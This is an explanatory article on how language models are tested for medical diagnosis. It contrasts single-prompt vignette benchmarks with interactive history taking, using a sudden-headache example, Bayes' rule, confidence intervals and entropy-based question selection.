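# Language-model diagnosis from fixed symptom prompts and its limits in interactive clinical use

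## What a fixed-prompt test leaves out of a consultation

Language-model diagnosis is the use of a language model to work out which illness could explain a person's symptoms. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT on such models. A person describes a complaint in ordinary words, and the chatbot replies with some possible causes, usually with advice on what to do next.

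Researchers have mostly evaluated language models' diagnoses with fixed-prompt tests, in which the model gets all the information about a case in one prompt and answers once. The case is typically a vignette, a short patient history written by clinicians or taken from a medical exam. The best models now get close to full marks on many exam-style tests. In a consultation, however, someone has to gather the information by asking questions. A fixed-prompt score doesn't measure that work or anything that happens after the answer.

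Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, including questions about lab results and healthier routines as well as symptoms. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Of those adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% used them to figure out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

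Doctors use AI too, but less often for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice and 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Who writes the prompt matters because a doctor can write a decent vignette, while a person with a headache at eleven at night generally can't. Seven in ten of ChatGPT's US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

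### A sudden headache as a vignette

An invented patient, a woman of 46, is carrying a box upstairs when she develops a violent headache that reaches its worst within a minute. She vomits, and her neck feels stiff. A vignette would give these details in three or four lines, along with a normal neurological examination, and end with a request for the most likely diagnosis. The expected answer is subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery wall).

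In this form the case is fairly easy, because nearly every detail points to the answer. *Approach to the Diagnosis and Management of Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* lists exertion at onset, fainting, vomiting, neck pain and seizures as features that make a bleed more likely, and vignette writers work from lists like this. Even the normal examination is consistent with the diagnosis, since up to half of patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage have one.

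A model's reply to the prompt has several parts, which researchers can score separately. The differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on that list. In *Using conversant artificial intelligence to improve diagnostic reasoning*, Scott, Miller and Crock (2024) cite a study of 302 difficult cases in which clinicians with help from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from 2023, reached a top-10 accuracy of 52%, against 44% for clinicians with search engines and similar resources. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer.

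The disposition is the recommended next step, which can range from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Recommending less urgent care than the case needs is called under-triage. For a patient with a haemorrhage, the disposition matters most. A reply that listed haemorrhage first but advised her to see her family doctor next week would get full marks for top-1 accuracy, even though she could die because of the delay.

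### The same headache as a consultation

Suppose instead that she opens with "my head hurts". That could describe a hangover or a subarachnoid haemorrhage. *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache* reports that this kind of bleed causes 0.5% to 6% of headaches seen in emergency departments, and it is presumably rarer among people who type the complaint into a phone.

In a consultation, everything in the vignette has to be obtained through history taking, which means questioning the patient about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances. The most useful question is how fast the headache came on. A thunderclap headache peaks in under a minute, and *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a Portuguese version of a checklist of headache warning signs, reports more than 100 published causes, of which subarachnoid haemorrhage is the most common. Estimates of its share vary. *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache*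 attributes about 15% of thunderclap headaches to subarachnoid haemorrhage, while the figure was 6.2% in a multicentre cohort of patients without neurological signs, cited in *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*. On most of these figures, learning that the headache peaked within a minute raises the probability of a haemorrhage several times over.

A patient with a headache may not mention how quickly it came on. She may well talk about how bad the pain is, but according to *Other primary headaches*, the speed of onset helps with the diagnosis and severity doesn't. A questioner who asks her to rate the pain from one to ten therefore learns almost nothing that helps with the diagnosis, even if her answer is accurate.

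*Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard checklist for this situation, the Ottawa SAH Rule. It covers alert adults with no neurological deficit whose new headache peaked within an hour and did not follow an injury. A doctor should investigate if at least one of six conditions is met: the patient is 40 or older, the headache was a thunderclap, it began during exertion, the neck hurts or is stiff, someone saw the patient pass out, or the neck won't bend forward properly on examination. The woman meets at least four. But her own account is not enough to establish two of the six, because passing out needs a witness and the neck needs a physical examination, which a chatbot working by text cannot do.

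The rule misses almost nobody with a bleed, but its specificity, the share of people without a bleed whom it correctly clears, was only 23.7% across eight studies. About three-quarters of people without a bleed therefore still go on to further tests. If the woman's result is positive, the doctor does not yet have a diagnosis and sends her for a scan.

### How far one answer should move the diagnosis

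The arithmetic for revising a diagnosis is Bayes' rule:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

The probability of disease D after seeing evidence E is the probability of E in people who have D, times the probability of D beforehand, divided by the overall probability of E.

The woman's scan is a good example. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* (Walton, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of computed tomography (CT), a type of X-ray scan, in people with sudden severe headache. About 10.8% of those scanned within six hours of onset had a bleed. The scan's sensitivity, the share of bleeds it picked up, was 98.7%, and there were almost no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such people, 108 have a bleed, and the scan misses about 1.4 of them on average. The other 892 also get a clear result, so there are about 1.4 bleeds among 893 clear scans. Walton and colleagues report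 a similar rate of 0.15%, or one bleed for every 658 clear scans.

The scan misses more bleeds after six hours, because spinal fluid dilutes the blood and the haemoglobin in it breaks down. The larger of two studies found a sensitivity of 85.7%. At that sensitivity and the same starting probability of 10.8%, the chance of a bleed after a clear scan is about 1.7%, or one in 59. People who come in late probably have a lower starting probability, so one in 59 overstates the risk somewhat. Her answer to "when did it start?" therefore changes the probability of a bleed after a clear scan roughly elevenfold. It can determine whether her doctors stop there or go on to a lumbar puncture, in which they draw spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back and look for blood.

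### The two tasks written out

In a fixed-prompt test, the model receives a complete case description x and returns an answer f(x). Its score is the share of cases in which f(x) matches the correct diagnosis y or, for top-k accuracy, in which y is among the first k entries of f(x).

A consultation has no x at the outset. It has an opening complaint, o₀, and then a growing record:

hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, … , aₜ, oₜ)

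Each a is something the questioner did and each o is what came back. The questioner needs a policy, π, which is a rule that takes the record so far and picks the next move: a question, a test, or a stop with a differential diagnosis and a disposition. After T moves, one can judge the policy by a total cost:

cost = L(final answer, y) + c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)

Here L is the harm from a wrong or badly handled final answer, and each c is the harm from a step along the way, such as lost time, radiation from a scan or pain from a lumbar puncture. L is much larger for some errors than for others. A plain accuracy score counts an unnecessary scan for a migraine the same as sending home a patient with a haemorrhage, though the scan takes up an afternoon and the missed haemorrhage can be fatal.

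A further difference is that every model in a fixed-prompt test gets the same input x, whereas in a consultation x depends on the policy used to gather it.

 A poor question early on leaves a hole in the record, and every later step works from the record with the hole in it.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the choice of questions can change a diagnosis. It presents two dialogues that open with the same sentence, about a persistent headache that has lasted three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. One questioner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and reaches the correct diagnosis. The other immediately settles on migraine or tension, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. Everything the patient said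 in the second dialogue could have been true. The paper classes the outcome as harm through delayed care, in addition to a wrong diagnosis. The dialogues are illustrations, so they don't show how often models make this kind of mistake.

In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) built a policy for choosing questions and tested it on 4,421 cases. A language model plays the patient from a written case record. It answers only from the record and otherwise says it doesn't know. The questioning model chooses each question based on the conversation so far, and after every reply it lists three candidate diagnoses with its confidence in each. It stops when one of them reaches 95%, or after 20 turns.

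A more elaborate version, with extra components for summarising the dialogue and spotting missing evidence, closed 52.3% of the gap between this simple questioner and a full-information oracle. The underlying model was GPT-4o, which is old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models. The score also measures only whether the final diagnosis was right and doesn't include the c terms in the cost above.

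### What a finished case takes for granted

The writer of a vignette decides which facts matter, usually already knowing the diagnosis. In practice, much of the difficulty of diagnosis lies in selecting those facts. Scott and colleagues cite estimates that 10–15% of diagnoses are incorrect, and they attribute most preventable errors to faults in gathering background information and in fitting symptoms, signs and circumstances together. A fixed-prompt test gives the model the information it needs, so it tests only how well the model fits that information together.

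The facts in a vignette are also true and complete by design. Real patients misunderstand questions, forget things and describe them imprecisely. Rawson and colleagues warn that the reported time of onset can be wrong, and that the studies behind the six-hour threshold rarely measured how often. Applying the elevenfold difference in what a clear scan means therefore depends on how accurately someone in severe pain remembers the time of onset.

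The facts of a case also change over time. Between 10% and 43% of people with a bleed from an aneurysm have had a warning headache days or weeks earlier, according to *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache*. If the woman had asked a chatbot about such a headache two weeks earlier, "probably harmless" might have been a fair reading of what she typed, but it would have needed revising when the next headache came. Test results can change too. The yellow tinge that old blood gives to spinal fluid can take twelve hours to develop, so a lumbar puncture four hours after the bleed can miss it.

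A fixed-prompt test ends with one answer, but naming the disease comes near the start of the woman's care. If her scan is clear and she came in late, the 2023 American stroke guideline recommends a lumbar puncture. The 2019 policy of the American emergency physicians accepts a scan of the arteries as an alternative and calls for the patient to share in the choice, so somebody has to explain it to her. Many people with her complaint never get a satisfying diagnosis. In *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues reviewed the records of 588 alert patients at a Norwegian hospital. Subarachnoid haemorrhage accounted for 9.9% of them, and 57.5% received only an unspecific headache diagnosis. A test that needs one correct label per case can't easily include that majority.

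In a fixed-prompt test, each diagnosis is checked against an answer key. Sjulstad and colleagues had to check hospital diagnoses by following patients admitted between 2008 and 2020 until April 2022, looking for deaths or readmissions from a bleed that the hospital had overlooked. They found none. Often nobody does this kind of checking for chatbot users. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them, an estimated 14 million US adults in a 30-day period. If one of them stayed at home with a warning headache, no hospital would have a record of the advice to review.

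## What scores on fixed symptom prompts measure

*LLMs in Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta and Pande, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini on a fixed-prompt test small enough to analyze by hand. DeepSeek-R1 named the right disease in 76% of cases and o3-mini in 72%. Both are general-purpose models from early 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, but researchers still use the same test design.

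### Fifty symptom lists and one prompt

For each disease, Gupta and Pande compiled the symptoms listed by health reference sources, including the Mayo Clinic, WebMD and the World Health Organization, and put each list into the same prompt. The prompt described the model as a medical assistant specialising in disease classification and presented the symptoms as a patient's. The model had to give a disease category, exactly one specific disease, a confidence of low, medium or high, and two or three lines each on next steps and its reasoning. If unsure, it could request a hint, but the wording supplied for the request mentioned only a list of possible disease categories. The model had no way to learn further details about the symptoms, such as how long a cough had lasted.

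Each case was worth two points, one for the exact disease and one for the category. The overall score is the average of the two:

overall accuracy = (disease points + category points) / 2N

where N is the number of cases. DeepSeek-R1 got the category right in 88% of cases, so its overall accuracy was (76 + 88) / 2 = 82%. For o3-mini the figures were 78% and 75%. A model that mistakes one lung disease for another still gets half marks on this measure. The next steps earned no points.

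The results suggest that the test used 50 cases, five in each of ten disease categories. An appendix gives each model's score in each category, and all twenty scores are multiples of 20%, as they would be with five cases per category. With ten per category, a score such as 70% or 90% would almost certainly have appeared. Each model's category scores also average exactly to its overall score, 76% for DeepSeek-R1 and 72% for o3-mini, as they should if the categories are equal in size. If there were 50 cases, DeepSeek-R1 got 38 right and o3-mini got 36.

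### A gap of two cases

A percentage from 50 cases can be well off the rate that the model would show on thousands of similar ones. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that underlying rate. If a model gets a share p right out of n cases, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A score of 38 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%, and a score of 36 out of 50 has one of about 58% to 83%. The two intervals mostly overlap.

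Both models answered the same cases, so a paired comparison is fairer. DeepSeek-R1 scored one case higher in cancer, kidney disease and respiratory disease, and one case lower in autoimmune disease. If the models differed on only those four cases, the split was three to one, and four coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. Any further disagreements that cancelled out within a category would make the evidence of a difference even weaker. A researcher would need roughly 1,900 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 72% and 76%, or somewhat fewer if both models were given the same cases.

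The category scores are even less reliable. On respiratory disease, DeepSeek-R1 got two out of five right (40%) and o3-mini got one (20%). Two out of five is compatible with an underlying rate between 12% and 77%. Even five out of five, which DeepSeek-R1 scored in mental health, neurology and cancer, is compatible with a rate as low as 57%. Gupta and Pande suggest that the respiratory scores were low because lung diseases such as asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease share many symptoms. That may well be right, but the two models' seven wrong answers are too few to establish it.

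DeepSeek-R1 reported high confidence in 46 of 50 cases (92%) and o3-mini in 34 (68%). Both reported medium confidence in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 got 12 diseases wrong and gave only four answers at medium confidence, so at least eight of its wrong answers came with high confidence, and at most 38 of its 46 high-confidence answers (83%) were right. o3-mini got 14 diseases wrong and gave 16 answers at medium confidence, so all of its high-confidence answers could have been right. Gupta and Pande take DeepSeek-R1's higher confidence as a sign of "a more reliable decision-making process", but o3-mini may have been better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

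Tests of this size are still appearing. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes they had written, about five in each of ten categories. These cases are at least less tidy than a website's symptom list, because some are borderline and others contain misleading cues.

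### Textbook symptoms and telltale words

Gupta and Pande describe their lists as representing real-world presentations, which I doubt a doctor would accept.

A reference page lists the typical symptoms of a disease. In this test, the model receives those symptoms and has to name the disease. The models' training data very probably included such pages. A real patient usually has only some of the listed symptoms, has a few unrelated ones, and describes them all in different words from those on the page.

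The public dataset Symptom2Disease looks closer to how people talk. It contains 1,200 first-person descriptions, 50 for each of 24 conditions, averaging about 31 words. Its documentation doesn't make clear who wrote them. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) uses the dataset to test Clef-Flash, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Clef-Flash assigns a probability to each disease on a fixed list and writes no text.

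Ahmed tuned Clef-Flash, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 960 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 240. For comparison, he trained some much simpler classifiers on the same 960. These start with no medical knowledge. They count words and pairs of adjacent words, give more weight to the ones that are rare across the dataset, and add up the evidence for each disease. The best two each got 237 of the 240 right (98.75%, interval 96.4% to 99.6%). The tuned Clef-Flash got 229 right (95.42%, interval 92.0% to 97.4%), even though Ahmed had chosen its best version using scores on the test cases. The simpler classifiers take less than a thousandth of a second per description on a laptop.

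Counting words works here because each disease in the dataset has its own vocabulary. "Silvery scales" points to psoriasis almost by itself, and in an example written by Ahmed, deleting the phrase changed the tuned model's answer to impetigo. With 40 training examples of each disease, a classifier has many chances to learn such phrases. It doesn't have to handle negation, vague wording or a patient with two conditions at once.

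Low scores on this dataset are also hard to interpret. Clef-Flash scored only 65% before tuning. When Ahmed ran the untuned model through its online service, it recognised none of the ten asthma descriptions, but after tuning it recognised all ten. A model of that size presumably already contained the basic facts about asthma, so it probably learned from the training examples how this dataset describes asthma.

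### What the answer options give away

Symptom2Disease limits the model to 24 possible answers, and an exam question usually has four or five, but someone typing symptoms into a phone supplies no list. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's specialised medical model, had the largest losses, of 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

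Some of that drop comes from questions that depend on their answer options. One asks for "the true statement" about a lower molar, which has no single answer once the options are removed. Questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, describe a particular patient and are less affected. On those, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 94.7% to 76.5%.

The amount of text may also have affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's prompts and answers together averaged about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question with the options and about 490 without them. For the larger MedGemma, the averages were about 1,600 and 180. Four short options can't account for differences that large, so the multiple-choice prompts probably contained other material or led the models to produce more reasoning. Either could have raised the multiple-choice scores.

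Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced only the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 MedQA questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions. GPT-4o fell from 58 correct answers to 33, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The two models in Gupta and Pande's comparison declined least, but their ranking reversed, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54.

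Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should score the same on both versions, since the medicine in the question hasn't changed. But the altered question is also harder. Exam questions tend to ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and a model can answer those by picking the strongest option. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to reject every other option. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, though Bedi and colleagues didn't test any. The differences between models are more informative than the drop itself. The two that lost least are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

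Newer models seem to rely less on ruling out bad options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options from several related questions into one long list. Models could still see the correct answers but could no longer succeed by eliminating two or three weak alternatives. On questions about long reading passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of eleven models, lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. On a set of medical questions with images, nine other models lost between 2.5 and 8 points, though none had scored above 43% before the change. The larger drops that Nananukul and Kejriwal found came from hiding the correct answer altogether, so strong models may still gain a good deal from recognising it.

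A list of options also guarantees that the right answer is listed. Eltahir and colleagues removed some of the correct answers and let the models reply "none". On the medical questions, when the correct answer was missing, the nine models still picked one of the remaining options at least 96% of the time. Models can do well even without the evidence a question is supposed to require. In an example from Gu (2025), GPT-5 guessed the right answer to an image question without seeing the image and justified it with faulty reasoning.

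### Questions the models may have seen before

Exam benchmarks are public and widely copied online, so a model's training data may contain the test. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely publish their training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this indirectly by showing each model only the four answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. Across the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on questions the model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest.

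Further checks mostly suggest that this is not memorisation, though it looks like it. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model inspect 120 successful reconstructions. In 107 of them, the options and ordinary textbook knowledge were enough to work out the question, and none reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. They also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. When the prompt named the dataset, 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word, compared with 4 of 2,160 when it didn't. Some questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which could explain much of the gap in accuracy.

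These checks would miss a model that had learned the content of a question without its wording, for instance from study notes. One remedy is to keep producing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated for this purpose. New questions wouldn't help with a test like Gupta and Pande's, because its answer key comes from public websites.

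### Equal numbers of every disease

Symptom2Disease has 50 descriptions of malaria and 50 of the common cold. Equal numbers make diseases easy to compare, but they change how likely a positive answer is to be correct.

For example, the test set had 10 descriptions of dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, and 230 of other conditions. Ahmed's tuned model answered "dengue" for 8 of the 10 dengue descriptions and 4 of the 230 others, so 67% of its dengue answers (8 of 12) were right. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 patients in places where dengue is more or less common.

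| Share of patients with dengue | Correct "dengue" answers | Wrong "dengue" answers | Chance that "dengue" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,737 | 4% |
| 1 in 24, as in the test | 3,333 | 1,667 | 67% |
| 1 in 2, as in a severe outbreak | 40,000 | 870 | 98% |

These figures are rough, because four false alarms are too few to estimate an error rate precisely and the rate would change with the mix of other illnesses. The model's accuracy on individual descriptions is the same in every row, but the answer "dengue" goes from nearly always wrong in the first row to nearly always right in the last. A chatbot could adjust for this if it were told where the person lived and had recently travelled, which a bare list of symptoms doesn't include.

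The mix of cases similarly affects triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. One widely used set has 48 plain-language vignettes of fewer than 50 words each, split evenly between emergencies, cases that need care within a day, cases that need care within a week, and cases suitable for self-care. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered all 48 and recommended the right level of urgency in 133 of 144 answers (92%). Most of their errors were too cautious. GPT-3, an older model, had got 34 of 48 right. The prompt also affects scores. In March 2025, eight models did better at triage when the prompt first showed them the other 47 vignettes with their answers, but they also recommended needlessly urgent care more often.

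*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compares traditional vignettes with ones designed to represent the people who would actually use a triage tool. Language models scored 57.8% on the traditional set and 67.6% on the representative one, so the more realistic test appears to be easier. The breakdown gives a different picture:

| | Traditional vignettes | Representative vignettes |
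|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergencies that need care | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Self-care | 18.7% | 6.15% |
| All vignettes | 57.8% | 67.6% |

The total for the traditional set equals the average of its three rows, which suggests that the set has equal numbers of each kind of case. The same average for the representative set would be 50.5%. Its actual total is higher, so it must contain a larger share of non-emergencies, where the models do best. The models told almost no patients in the representative set to stay at home, even when that was the right advice.

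Scores are lower still on real patients' cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports results for seven models, including two versions of ChatGPT-5, on 39,375 cases from a Greek university hospital. The best models matched the physicians' urgency rating in 61.7% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 92% on the vignettes, because the hospital used a different, five-level scale and the answer key was the rating a doctor gave at the time. Another doctor might have rated some of those patients differently, so even an excellent model would fall short of 100%.

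### What fixed prompts are good for

Fixed prompts are cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to get answers from twelve models to 3,076 multiple-choice questions, or about a sixth of a cent per answer. Grading free-text replies with another model cost them about $105 more. Few other methods let a small university team compare this many models on this many cases.

Fixed prompts also make tests repeatable. Every model gets the same words, so a researcher can change one thing, such as the answer options, and measure the effect. Repeating a test exactly requires some care, because companies can update their models without notice. Nananukul and Kejriwal published all the models' outputs so that others could recheck the scoring.

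A fixed prompt is particularly good at exposing missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 67.5% on MedQA with the answer options and 35.1% without them. A model that can't name the disease when given all the facts is unlikely to do better when it has to collect them first, so a hospital could reasonably rule it out on this evidence alone. Answer keys also catch errors that a reader might miss. Nananukul and Kejriwal show two models from the same company answering one question with equally fluent and confident explanations that differ on a single anatomical fact, which makes one of the answers wrong.

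The answer keys also contain mistakes. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 keys, and it judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has confirmed those judgements, but they suggest that flaws in the test partly account for the last few points below 100%.

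Fixed tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach that ceiling. On Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* (2026), the top ten models in April 2026 were within 0.7 points of each other. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, ranked first with 96.52%.

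## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

History taking is a series of decisions about what to ask next and when to stop. Researchers have proposed rules for these decisions and measured how well models do without such rules. Most of the measurements used models from before mid-2026.

### How much a question is expected to tell

Entropy measures how uncertain a questioner is about the diagnosis, in bits:

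H(D) = −Σ P(d) log₂ P(d)

The sum runs over the possible diagnoses d. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and one bit when two diagnoses are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer a weighted by its probability:

gain(q) = H(D) − Σ P(a) H(D | a)

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) states the usual rule for interactive diagnosis, which is to ask the question with the largest expected gain given the conversation so far.

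Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their head hurts, and there are only three possible causes. All the probabilities below are invented.

| | Tension headache | Migraine | Brain haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any questions | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a yes to "Does light hurt?" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a yes to "Did it peak within a minute?" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

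The entropy before the question is 0.94 bits. Out of 10,000 such people, 3,070 would say that light hurts, and 2,320 of those have migraine. A yes raises the probability of migraine from 29% to 76%, while a no raises the probability of tension headache from 70% to 91%. The average entropy after the answer is 0.60 bits, so the question provides about 0.34 bits of information on average.

Only 375 of the 10,000 would say that their headache peaked within a minute. The other 9,625 would say no, which hardly changes the relative probabilities of tension headache and migraine. This question yields about 0.04 bits of information, roughly an eighth as much as the question about light.

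But 90 of those 375 people have a haemorrhage, so a yes raises its probability from 1% to 24%. It also raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.55 bits, because all three diagnoses are now plausible. The answer could save the person's life even though it makes the questioner less certain of the diagnosis.

### Putting harm into the choice

Entropy treats all diagnoses alike, so a question about a fatal illness can score the same as one about a harmless illness. One fix is to count the harm that follows from each decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sending home a person with a haemorrhage causes 1,000 units of harm and scanning a person without one causes 20. A scan is then worthwhile when the probability of a haemorrhage is above about 2%.

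Without any questions, the probability is 1%, so everyone goes home, at an average loss of 10 units per person. A yes to the question about light raises the probability to 1.6%, and a no lowers it to 0.7%. Both are below 2%, so everyone still goes home, the average loss is still 10 units, and the question has no value for this decision.

If the chatbot asks about the onset instead, the 375 people who say yes go for a scan. This misses only 10 of the 100 haemorrhages and lowers the average loss to about 1.6 units. Onset is still the better question if a missed haemorrhage counts as ten times the loss. Everyone should then have a scan by default. The answer about light still changes nobody's care, but asking about onset spares 96% of people the scan.

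The choice of question should therefore depend on potential harm as well as information gain. Information gain works well for choosing between diagnoses with similar stakes, such as migraine and tension headache. When a dangerous illness is possible, the questioner should ask a question whose answer could change what the person does next.

### Stopping at a confidence threshold

When early language models could choose whether to ask questions, they often asked none. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on two small sets of real consultations, with a second copy of GPT-4 playing the patient. GPT-4 could ask up to five questions per case, but it averaged 0.2 to 0.7 across three different prompts. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 made two fewer correct diagnoses out of 142 on one set when it could ask questions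 than when it could not, and three more out of 104 on the other.

Their remedy, Chain of Diagnosis, makes the model write down how sure it is before it decides whether to stop. Each reply has five steps:

1. The model summarises the patient's symptoms.
2. A search program picks a few candidate diseases from a database of 9,604 and adds an encyclopedia entry for each.
3. The model analyses how well each candidate fits the symptoms.
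4. It gives each candidate a confidence, and the confidences add up to 1.
5. If the highest confidence is above a set threshold, the model gives that diagnosis. Otherwise it asks about another symptom.

To teach a model this routine, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 48,020 patients from the encyclopedia entries. They then trained an open model with 34 billion parameters on worked examples and called the result DiagnosisGPT. In the training examples, the next question was about the symptom that most reduced the entropy of the confidences. DiagnosisGPT learned to imitate these choices and doesn't calculate entropy when it talks to a patient.

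The threshold gives whoever runs the system a way to trade questions for accuracy. Chen and colleagues showed this on 1,148 real cases, each with three candidate diagnoses:

| Confidence threshold | Average questions asked | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 62.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 65.3% |

DiagnosisGPT had only a small advantage over GPT-4, which scored 62.5% on the same cases after an average of 0.6 questions. Writing out confidences seems to help, since a version trained to decide directly scored 59.2% after 0.8 questions, while the full version scored 62.4% at a threshold of 0.5. Choosing among only three candidates also makes the task much easier. When DiagnosisGPT had to choose from all 9,604 diseases, it scored 44.2% after 3.3 questions.

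The headache example shows two weaknesses of stopping at a probability threshold. Tension headache starts at 70%, so with a threshold of 60% the model would diagnose it without asking anything. The threshold also ignores which conditions make up the other 30%. With a stopping rule based on harm, the model would keep asking questions as long as a feasible one could still change the person's care.

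The method's other weakness is how it picks symptoms for the training examples. Its formula calculates the entropy as if the patient had the symptom, ignoring the possibility of a no. On the invented headache figures, the light question scores 0.06 bits, while the onset question scores minus 0.61 because a yes to it would make the diagnosis less certain. Training examples chosen this way would tend to leave out questions that can reveal an unexpected danger.

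### Weighing the possible answers

In *Ask Patients with Patience*, Zhu and Wu (2025) propose a method closer to the textbook calculation. Their system matches the patient's complaint to a page in the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and uses phrases such as "most common causes" to estimate how likely each listed cause is. It then generates several questions with plausible answers and estimates how likely each answer would be under each disease. The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate how each answer would change the disease probabilities, and asks the question that should leave the least entropy.

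However, the printed formula has a mistake. It adds up each diagnosis's probabilities across all the answers before calculating the entropy. In the headache example, tension headache with a yes to the light question has a probability of 0.07 and tension headache with a no has 0.63, which add up to the original 0.70. Migraine and haemorrhage also return to their original probabilities. The same happens with any other question whose answers cover every possibility, so all such questions get the same score. The correct calculation finds the entropy after each answer separately and then takes the average. If the software follows the printed formula, its ranking of questions depends on which answers the model left out.

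Zhu and Wu tested the system on 70 cases from a Chinese online medical service, with the model DeepSeek-V3 playing the patients. They used embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each predicted disease name was to the correct one. After six rounds, the average similarity was 85.7%, against 83.8% for a model simply told to ask a follow-up question. The names of two different diseases can be quite similar in meaning, so these figures don't measure accuracy, and the two-point difference is hard to interpret.

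The system also became more confident without getting noticeably closer to the right answer. Its similarity score was already 85.5% in the second round, and it rose by only 0.3 points between the third and sixth rounds, while entropy fell from 2.51 to 1.95. Falling entropy is therefore a poor signal to stop unless someone has checked that the probabilities are accurate.

Even a well-chosen question fails if the patient misunderstands it. Zhu and Wu's system replaces "Do you feel dizzy?" with a question about whether the person is losing their balance or the surroundings seem to spin. A yes to the original question wouldn't distinguish between these two symptoms.

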